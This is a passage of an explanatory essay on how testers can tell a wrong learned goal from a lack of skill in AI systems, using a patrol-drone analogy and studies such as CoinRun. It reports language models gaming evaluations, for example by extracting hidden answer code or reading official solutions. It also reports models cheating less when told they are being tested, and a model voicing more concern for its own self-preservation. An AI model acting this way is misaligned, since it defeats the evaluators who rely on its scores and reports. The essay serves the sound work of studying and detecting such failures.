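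The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain model size, and the agent's behaviour changed much as it did on the slip road. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A tester who had tried only the smaller agents would have had no warning of it, so a reassuring trend across smaller versions is weak evidence about the next, larger one.

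Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward, which also counted political cost, fell slightly. A better camera on a drone would be a similar improvement.

The fifth premise fails in the game Riverraid, which shows how the marker can miss a wrong goal. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew more skilfully, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Their error shrank as they became more capable, although nobody had rewarded them for the score.

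All nine proxies were badly written rewards, so the experiment concerns specification gaming. It also varied capability while holding the reward fixed, which most later comparisons do not do.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in four small Qwen language models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The models began cheating at about the time their true reward levelled off (in two of them) or dropped (in the other two).

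### When bigger language models do worse

"Inverse scaling" occurs when larger models perform worse on a task. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected examples through a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation spanned five orders of magnitude. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest prize category.

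In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes of such results:

- The model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
- It does an easier "distractor" task in place of the real one.
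- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

Of these, a distractor task is the closest to a candidate goal, because testers can name it in advance and check whether the errors match it.

The organisers also hired people to check the answers, because a faulty answer key produces inverse scaling too. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in the key, the best models would get the worst scores. Similarly, a more capable drone could score worse if someone entered the wrong coordinates for the vehicle.

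Larger models soon reversed many of the trends. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 tasks to PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest an untested explanation, which they call speculative. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, so they score at about chance. Medium models can do the distractor task, which lowers their score. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. If this is right, a rising error may be a stage in acquiring a skill. But scores often recovered only partly, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

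Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task that tested whether models would ignore instructions planted in their input.

A short series of drones could therefore mislead testers either way. Error that grows across three versions might shrink in later ones, as in a U-shaped trend, and error that shrinks might start growing at a phase transition. Wei and colleagues also found that one worked example in the prompt made the trend on all four remaining tasks U-shaped or flat. When so little help changes the trend, the system is more likely to have misunderstood the task than to have a settled wrong goal.

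### Longer reasoning

Companies also improve models by letting them reason longer before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions and the model chose how long to reason.

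However, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distractions were pieces of Python code and the researchers set the reasoning budget. Accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic tests and declined very little on tasks from the inverse scaling contest, so the causes of the decline with longer reasoning probably differ from those that make larger models worse.

Errors that grow with longer reasoning are poor evidence for wrong goals. A model that loses track of a trivial question has been distracted, and in the "hot mess" experiments longer reasoning also made errors more scattered. It is more suggestive that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned longer. But reasoning length is not itself a measure of capability, and testers who used it as one would get different slopes for different models.

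### A capability score that depends on cheating

Cheating makes the graph's other axis, METR's time horizon, harder to measure for recent models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

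| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its evaluation covers one model, so it cannot show whether cheating increases with capability. It does show that capability and goal failure can be hard to measure separately, because the highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest and they differ only in how METR treated the cheating. A tester who plotted cheating against time horizon could therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol at very different points on the graph. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported in November that such capabilities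 are getting harder to measure.

Testers can avoid the problem with the drone by measuring its skills on tasks where the candidate goal gives no advantage. For example, they could time it through an obstacle course over open ground and separately test whether it can pick out the cross in aerial photographs.

### Cheating across model generations

If cheating were a wrong goal that grows with capability, newer models should cheat more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of runs in which models had passed a test. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a specific method of cheating, evidence that the model used it knowingly, and a connection to the score. The clearest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The table gives the share of the compared tasks on which at least one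 pass was a violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Taken alone, the second column of results shows a steep positive slope for both companies. The later models also committed violations on tasks where the earlier models had not. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 had no violations, and the reverse happened on one task.

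The researchers do not attribute the sudden fall to better alignment, because they did not make sure that every model had the same access to the internet or to the project's version history. Reading the official solution in that history was the most common method of cheating. Selection also contributed to the fall, because a model that stops cheating on a task often fails it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. However, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so selection explains only a small part of Anthropic's fall.

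Other series show no rise. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found no clear link with capability and thinks that training methods strongly influence the rate. It still expects cheating to become more worrying in more capable models, which could find unforeseen methods or hide them better. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that successful cheating is especially dangerous in areas such as military decision-making.

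*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found no significant overall trend over time on a fixed set of programming problems, but did find a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models.

These results don't refute the argument, because they don't meet its second premise. Companies change the training as well as the capability between models, and they may have trained the newer ones specifically not to cheat. That makes Pan and colleagues' agents a better test of the argument, even though they are much simpler. A contractor that retrains a weapon's AI system between versions will create the same difficulty.

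Violation rates also depend on the type of task. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in Luo and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro comparison, but it tried to cheat in 48.2% of cases on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety that plants ready-made answers where models can find them. Even so, its CheatBench rate was the lowest of any model tested, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found rates between 16.3% and 82.5% depending on the kind of task. If testers change the mix of tasks between versions, they can produce an upward or downward trend.

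### Other reasons for a rising slope

Stronger systems usually get harder assignments. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight coding models on twenty tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on tasks at the limit of what they could solve, a limit that moves as models improve. On Gabor and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent wrote the expected answers directly into its program on 0.7% of ordinary problems but on four of the nine whose tests rejected some valid answers. The researchers cannot rule out that newer models cheat as much as before, only on harder tasks. Similarly, a company that tests an improved drone on longer roads and in denser towns may record more misses even if the drone's goal hasn't changed. Repeating some of the original flights with every version would show whether this had happened.

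Wider access has a similar effect. A drone without a radio can't interfere with the scoring system, whatever its goal. If a new version has both better planning and a network connection, testers will not know which one caused a new kind of error.

Graders also improve. A better grader finds violations that the old one missed, so the recorded rate rises even if behaviour stays the same. Testers can correct for this by keeping the logs from earlier versions of the system and rescoring them with the new grader.

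A falling rate can be just as misleading if the system recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short experiment on LessWrong, added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The author calls the work very tentative. METR said in June that it may become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

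Imitation of flawed data is harder to distinguish from a wrong goal, as the Codex example shows. Suppose a drone learned by copying human pilots who often gave up the search early and flew to the road's end. A more capable drone would copy this fault more exactly, so it would miss more often. But if it were only imitating, it should stop getting worse once it missed as often as the pilots did. If it goes on to miss much more often than they did, imitation alone is unlikely to explain it.

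### Improving one skill at a time

Even when the tasks, access and grader stay the same, the slope depends on which skill improves. The table compares four drones that miss a vehicle parked halfway along the road.

| Cause of the misses | Effect of better steering | Effect of practice at recognising the cross |
|---|---|---|
| Poor steering | Fewer misses | Little change |
| Never learned to pick out the cross | More finishes at the road's end | Fewer misses |
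| Colour-blind camera | More finishes at the road's end | Little change |
| Aims for the road's end | More finishes at the road's end | Little change |

With better steering, three of the four drones reach the wrong place more reliably, but only one of those three has a wrong goal. Errors that grow with capability are therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal unless testers have also improved the skill that the drone might lack. Practice at recognising the cross identifies the second drone, and a bench test of the camera identifies the third.

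Testers can measure a slope without waiting for new versions by limiting one finished drone. They can shorten its planning time, for example, or make its controls coarser, as Pan and colleagues did when they rounded their traffic agents' actions. Because the training stays the same across the series, this comes closer to meeting the second premise than comparing product generations does. The limits should be mild at first, because a drone that never flew with coarse controls in training may become confused as well as less skilful.

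## The same wrong aim in unfamiliar conditions

The vehicle stood at the end of the road on every training flight, so the training record cannot show whether the drone learned to aim for the vehicle or for the end of the road. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

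A cue-separation trial separates the intended goal from a feature that always accompanied it in training. For example, testers can park the vehicle halfway along the road instead of at its end. Flying the drones in fog or over an unfamiliar town does not separate the two, because if the vehicle is still at the road's end, a drone that seeks the vehicle and a drone that seeks the road's end will both succeed.

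### Which trials are informative

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this distinction precisely. A situation is non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. In a distinguishing situation, a system can act in a way that is best for the wrong goal but not for the right one.

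A few training situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. If they make up a share α of the training flights, and each flight scores between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average score by at most α. Suppose the vehicle was somewhere other than the road's end on one training flight in a hundred. A drone that always flies to the road's end could still score 0.99, so a company that stops training at 0.98 might end up with either that drone or one that flies to the vehicle.

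The fourth marker is present if, across several different shifts, one candidate goal predicts the system's failures better than the intended goal or random error does. To measure it, testers write down in advance how probable each explanation h makes each outcome x, and then multiply across the scenes:

P(results | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h) × … × P(xₙ | h)

Suppose there are six scenes, each with four places where the drone could finish. A drone with a given goal has a 90% chance of finishing at the place that goal predicts, with the remaining 10% split evenly among the other three. The drone finishes at the road's end in five scenes and at the vehicle in the sixth. If it is aiming for the road's end, these results are about 80 times as likely as if it finishes at random, and about 530,000 times as likely as if it is aiming for the vehicle.

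The second figure depends heavily on the invented 90%. The calculation also compares only the explanations that testers include. A colour-blind drone that searches until the road ends would produce much the same results, so testers need to include it as a separate explanation.

The shifts also have to be of different kinds. If the only change is to use six new parking places on one road, everything else at the end of the road stays where it was, including any warning sign.

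### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known cue-separation trial uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts on the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects the only reward, a coin on the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

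A raw success rate can hide this failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping up and down with the coin to its left. Langosco and colleagues calculated their baseline by counting how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agent did slightly better than that. Drone testers need a similar baseline, because a drone heading for the end of a road will pass over any vehicle parked on it.

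Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures separately. In these, the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end.

"The end of the level" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall there or simply moving right. So the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped at it or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

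The agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, suggested a different wrong goal. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. Testers who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

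### Mazes, gems and keys

In a second game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

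In another version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it). This is a goal failure only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. Drone testers face the same choice with an orange circle and a blue cross, so before the trial they should decide which features define the target.

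The third game rewarded agents only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its keys in the corner of the screen. The wrong goal was collecting keys, which had been a useful means of opening chests in training.

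### How much variation training needs

In CoinRun, small variations in the coin's position during training had a large effect on what agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

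Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that 2% is not a general rule. They trained agents in three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. A contractor's assurance that the training data "included some variation" is therefore weak evidence without the share of distinguishing levels and a test.

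They also tried training methods that look for situations with high regret:

regret = best achievable score − the system's score

A system with a wrong goal has high regret in distinguishing situations, so the search tends to find those situations even if nobody has identified the wrong goal. With cheese in the corner, every version of the method prevented the failure when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. Testers could run a similar search on a finished drone, looking for scenes where it does much worse than a good pilot. This would reduce the need to guess which feature to vary.

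However, the search cannot select a kind of scene that it never generates, and it needs a reliable estimate of the best achievable score. In the keys and chests world, one version that estimated this score from the agent's own past attempts did worse than ordinary training.

### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues ran another cue-separation trial by giving the sphere-visiting agent a misleading partner. They used 100 random seeds and simulated spaces 32 metres square, with obstacles and five target locations. In training, the partner had sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent had carried on in the order it remembered. This showed that the agent could navigate, imitate and remember.

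However, the intended response to a bad guide also requires the agent to notice the penalties and find the right order by exploring. Shah and colleagues list moving around and imitating as the agent's capabilities, but not exploring. The agent could see its past reward, so finding the order this way was possible in principle, but a trial with no partner would be a better check. If the agent could find the order alone, the capability condition would hold.

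Their example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, shows the capability more clearly. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model also handled one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Once the user answered "6", it gave the correct answer, 8.

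The user's reply added no information, so the model already had everything it needed to answer. It made some arithmetic mistakes elsewhere, but they do not explain why it asked the question. Comparing cases with different numbers of unknowns also helps to identify the wrong goal. "Ask at least once, then answer" fits every case, while "always ask two questions" does not fit those with one or three unknowns, and "ask only for what is missing" does not fit those with none.

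### Did the agent recognise the coin?

An agent that has only ever seen coins beside a wall may not recognise one in the middle of a level, a possibility Langosco and colleagues raise in their introduction. If that is what happened, the agent had a gap in perception, and its failure was not a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. The coin therefore had almost no influence on where the agent went. This could be because the agent cannot recognise the coin, or because it recognises the coin and ignores it. The 2% result does not show which explanation is correct either, because those agents may have learned from the extra levels to recognise displaced coins.

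The objection is weaker for the other games. The agent in the keys and chests game opened chests during the test, so it could evidently recognise and use them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a cheese-maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It found several channels, or sets of internal values, that tracked the cheese's location, even though the network often went to the corner instead.

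A simpler policy can make the check easier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent with the goal always in the top right corner. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of tests on what the agent observes. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal wherever it was.

Testers cannot read the drone's network in this way, but they could add a lamp to it. They would freeze the network and train only a small extra output that switches the lamp on when the cross is in view. They would train this output over open fields, with the vehicle in many positions. Then they would park the vehicle halfway along the road and log both the lamp and the route. If the lamp stays off as the drone passes, the drone probably failed to recognise the cross. If the lamp comes on and the drone still flies to the end of the road,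 poor recognition is a much less likely explanation. As a control, the testers should repeat the flight with a sheet over the cross, which should keep the lamp off.

A lit lamp, like the probe results in the grid-world study, shows that the network holds the information but doesn't show whether the drone uses it to steer. Testing that requires intervening inside the network, which researchers have recently done with models that control robot arms.

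### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up groceries. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, although a different object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

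Two goals could explain this result. The arm might go wherever it always went in that scene, or wherever the named object used to be. To tell these apart, the researchers requested a different object in the same scene. With three models, the arm still went to its usual place for that scene, so the new instruction had little effect. With the other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, it went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

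The researchers also looked for signs of recognition by measuring attention (how strongly one part of a network draws on another) from the words naming an object to regions of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, π0.5's attention to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In two related models, π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not shift to the new position. All three arms mostly went to the wrong place, but there was evidence that the model had located the object only in π0.5.

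They then blocked connections inside π0.5. By a stricter count, the unaltered model had reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. This fell to 0 when the image-processing part could not read the instruction, and rose to 64 when the movement-producing part could not read it directly. π0.5 was therefore already using the object's current position to steer, but the remembered position usually had more influence. With the direct connection blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict.

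Zhang and colleagues used this finding to strengthen one influence and remove the other, without retraining. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 then reached the target in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. They chose the settings partly on starting positions that also appear in the evaluation, so the gains may be slightly overstated. For the milk, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, which is good evidence that the model already had the skill. Results for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and the model's attention showed little preference for the sauce when the instruction named it, so that failure looks like one of perception.

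Emphasising the instruction does not reliably fix the problem. An existing method that amplifies the whole instruction reduced reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, because it also strengthened the tendency to reach for the old place.

How far the target is moved also matters. In a separate test, π0.5 reached every target that the researchers had moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. The researchers suggest that the arm heads for the familiar place and then corrects for what it sees nearby. A drone heading for the end of a road might also find a vehicle parked ten metres short of it without looking for the vehicle, so testers should move the vehicle a long way.

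The effect therefore still appears in recent robot models, at least in simulation. Larger datasets may not remove it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), another study of these models, argues that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation.

### Language models and the letter A

Researchers have produced the same kind of failure in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training answer was factually correct, but the models came to pursue the answer's position, including on data outside their training set. Further training without the position bias reversed this shift, though unevenly.

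This shows that the effect can occur in language models, but the researchers induced it deliberately with an extreme bias. The evidence is weaker for language-model agents that act over many steps. In the grid world described earlier, the model followed the goal square wherever it moved and had only a modest preference for useless keys. Cue-separation trials are also harder to design for these agents, because their training text is so varied that testers will rarely know which features always occurred together.

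### A constant offset can look like a wrong aim

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and diagnose a wrong goal when a drone only has a faulty sensor, such as the crooked camera described earlier. If they fly that drone over five unfamiliar towns, in rain and at dusk, but always park the vehicle at the end of the road, the drone will miss by ten metres to the same side every time. A candidate goal of "the verge beside the road's end" would then predict all five results.

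Moving the vehicle rules out that candidate goal, but a different wrong goal could move with the vehicle, as the crooked camera's error does. If all the training flights took place around noon, the drone may have learned to hover over the vehicle's shadow. To tell the two apart, the testers would have to approach from the opposite direction, which puts the camera's error on the other side of the vehicle, and fly again in late afternoon, when the shadow has moved.

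## What behaviour alone cannot show

Each of the trials described so far rules out some explanations of a miss. Critics of behavioural diagnosis argue that such trials can never establish which explanation is correct, for four reasons: many combinations of goal and skill fit the same behaviour, inability can look like indifference, observers read too much into striking episodes, and a system may behave differently in tests than in use.

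### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only a system's policy, π, and not its reward function or the planner that turns that reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces the first from the second. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore places no limits on the goal unless we make assumptions about the planner.

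Suppose the patrol drone can fly either to the vehicle or to the end of the road, and it flies to the end of the road. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | Value of the vehicle | Value of the road's end | How the drone chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the road's end, plans well | −1 | +1 | Takes the highest value |
| Wants the vehicle, plans backwards | +1 | −1 | Takes the lowest value |
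| Wants nothing, follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Always takes the road's end |

An error as small as a misplaced minus sign in the code that ranks destinations would make a drone plan backwards. That would be a malfunction, whereas a drone that plans well for the wrong goal, reaching the road's end, has a goal failure.

More flights will not separate these two explanations. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −p, which treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

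−p(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so both explanations predict the same flight even if testers move the vehicle, extend the road or hang a net.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the original. Empty explanations such as "follows a fixed rule" are always among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a human is much longer than an empty one because it has to specify every bias in detail. This argument may not apply to a drone, whose goal and planner could both be simple, but even then the realistic explanation would be only about as simple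 as its rivals.

People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative" assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Testers similarly assume that a drone that steers neatly round power lines is not choosing a destination that works against its own goal. This assumption is sensible, but the flight logs do not prove it.

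Engineers can sometimes check whether a drone has a wrong goal or a malfunction by replacing the code that ranks destinations with a version they know is correct. A drone with a misplaced minus sign will then fly to the vehicle, while one whose goal is the end of the road will not. This test requires access to the software, and it won't work on a network that turns camera images directly into steering, because there is no separate ranking code to replace.

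### Choosing the test conditions

An experimenter who can change an agent's surroundings learns much more about its goal than someone who watches it in one place. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that a further experiment can remove from ambiguity that is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, is harmless because it never changes what an agent does.

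In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value y, a square on the way, but less than x. Moving the walls reveals that it values y. Another layout shows that it will choose y over x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4.

Amin and Singh also describe a procedure for an experimenter who can freely change the agent's surroundings. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places. One experiment can include many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most valued place. The same method finds the least valued place. For every other place, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the most valued and least valued places. The odds at which the agent switches between the two options give that place's value on a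 scale from 0 to 1. With 16 places, it takes eight experiments to find the most and least valued, and seven more to determine all the other values to within 0.01.

The procedure assumes that the agent plans perfectly, which excludes the backwards planner from the start, so it does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change the surroundings at will. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that the result also depends on the agent seeing everything relevant and generalising perfectly to new surroundings, assumptions that are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

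Amin and Singh's second method is closer to what testers can do. The experimenter has a limited set of environments and picks each new one to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They tried this on grid mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method typically misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 points. Drone testers can apply the same principle by choosing the flight on which the remaining candidate goals would lead to the most different behaviour.

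### Predicting conditions nobody has tested

Testers also want to know what a system will do in conditions they have not tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how hard this is even for a competent system whose goal is known. The paper assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where people have observed it, and that it always chooses the action it expects to work best.

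Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the observed data, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had. Two internal models of the disease fit the original data exactly but give different predictions for the new patients. In one, treatment 0 would work for 20% of them and treatment 1 for 80%. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and its past behaviour does not show which one that is.

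Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. When the AI has no other information about the patient, it reduces to

share × (1 + advantage) > 1

Here "share" is the proportion of observed patients who had the new blood pressure, and "advantage" is how much more often the better treatment worked for those patients. In the example, treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the result is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is too low. Even if one treatment always worked and the other never did, more than half of the observed patients would need to have had the new blood pressure.

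The prediction is even less certain if the AI may have learned the wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much better the AI might rate treatment 1 than treatment 0 for the new patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. If its goal is known, the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If it pursues a stand-in that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Any value from −1 to 1 is possible if nobody knows how the stand-in relates to the real goal, or if the AI knows that conditions have changed but nobody has specified how.

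Behaviour reveals even less about some kinds of intention. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have led to the same outcome had the person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI could behave in any way and still believe its decisions are fair in this sense, so behaviour alone can never show that it "intends" to be unfair. They can infer more about its beliefs about harm. In the medical example, their formula implies that the AI may believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of the original patients.

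These are worst-case results. They rule out a decision only if no compatible internal model would lead to it, so a tester who will accept a probable prediction can make a more precise one. Observations from several environments also narrow the ranges. Testers can fly the drone in a particular condition that worries them, but they cannot do this for every condition it will meet. A record of good flights therefore supports predictions about similar flights much better than about very different ones.

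### Inability that looks like indifference

A low score is ambiguous even in conditions that testers have tried. Suppose two drones each find the vehicle on 20% of flights, while a drone that searches at random finds it on 10%. Separate skill tests suggest that the first drone could find it on 60% of flights and the second on only 25%. The goal-directedness score that Everitt and colleagues devised compares each drone's improvement over chance with the improvement its skills would allow:

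first drone: (20 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.2

second drone: (20 − 10) ÷ (25 − 10) ≈ 0.67

The first drone leaves most of its skill unused, while much of the second drone's poor record reflects a lack of skill.

Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest two-block tower and also set them three harder tasks. In one, the models had to divide blocks of known height between two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers separately measured how many arrangements each model could think of, how accurately it could judge them, and how well it could pick the best. In another, the models also had to build the towers, while the software randomly altered 20% of their actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last, the block heights were also unknown.

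The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. The score also differed from raw performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high when they had to plan and build the towers, although neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but did no better than the other models when it also had to find the design. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but they were still much shorter than its measured skills predicted.

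This is a good reply to the objection, as long as the system tries in the skill tests. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. If a system holds back on both, testers will underestimate its skill and overestimate how fully it uses that skill.

The score also covers only the goal the testers assigned. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. A score of 0.2 therefore does not show whether the drone is heading for the road's end instead, so testers still need a cue-separation trial to find out.

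### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

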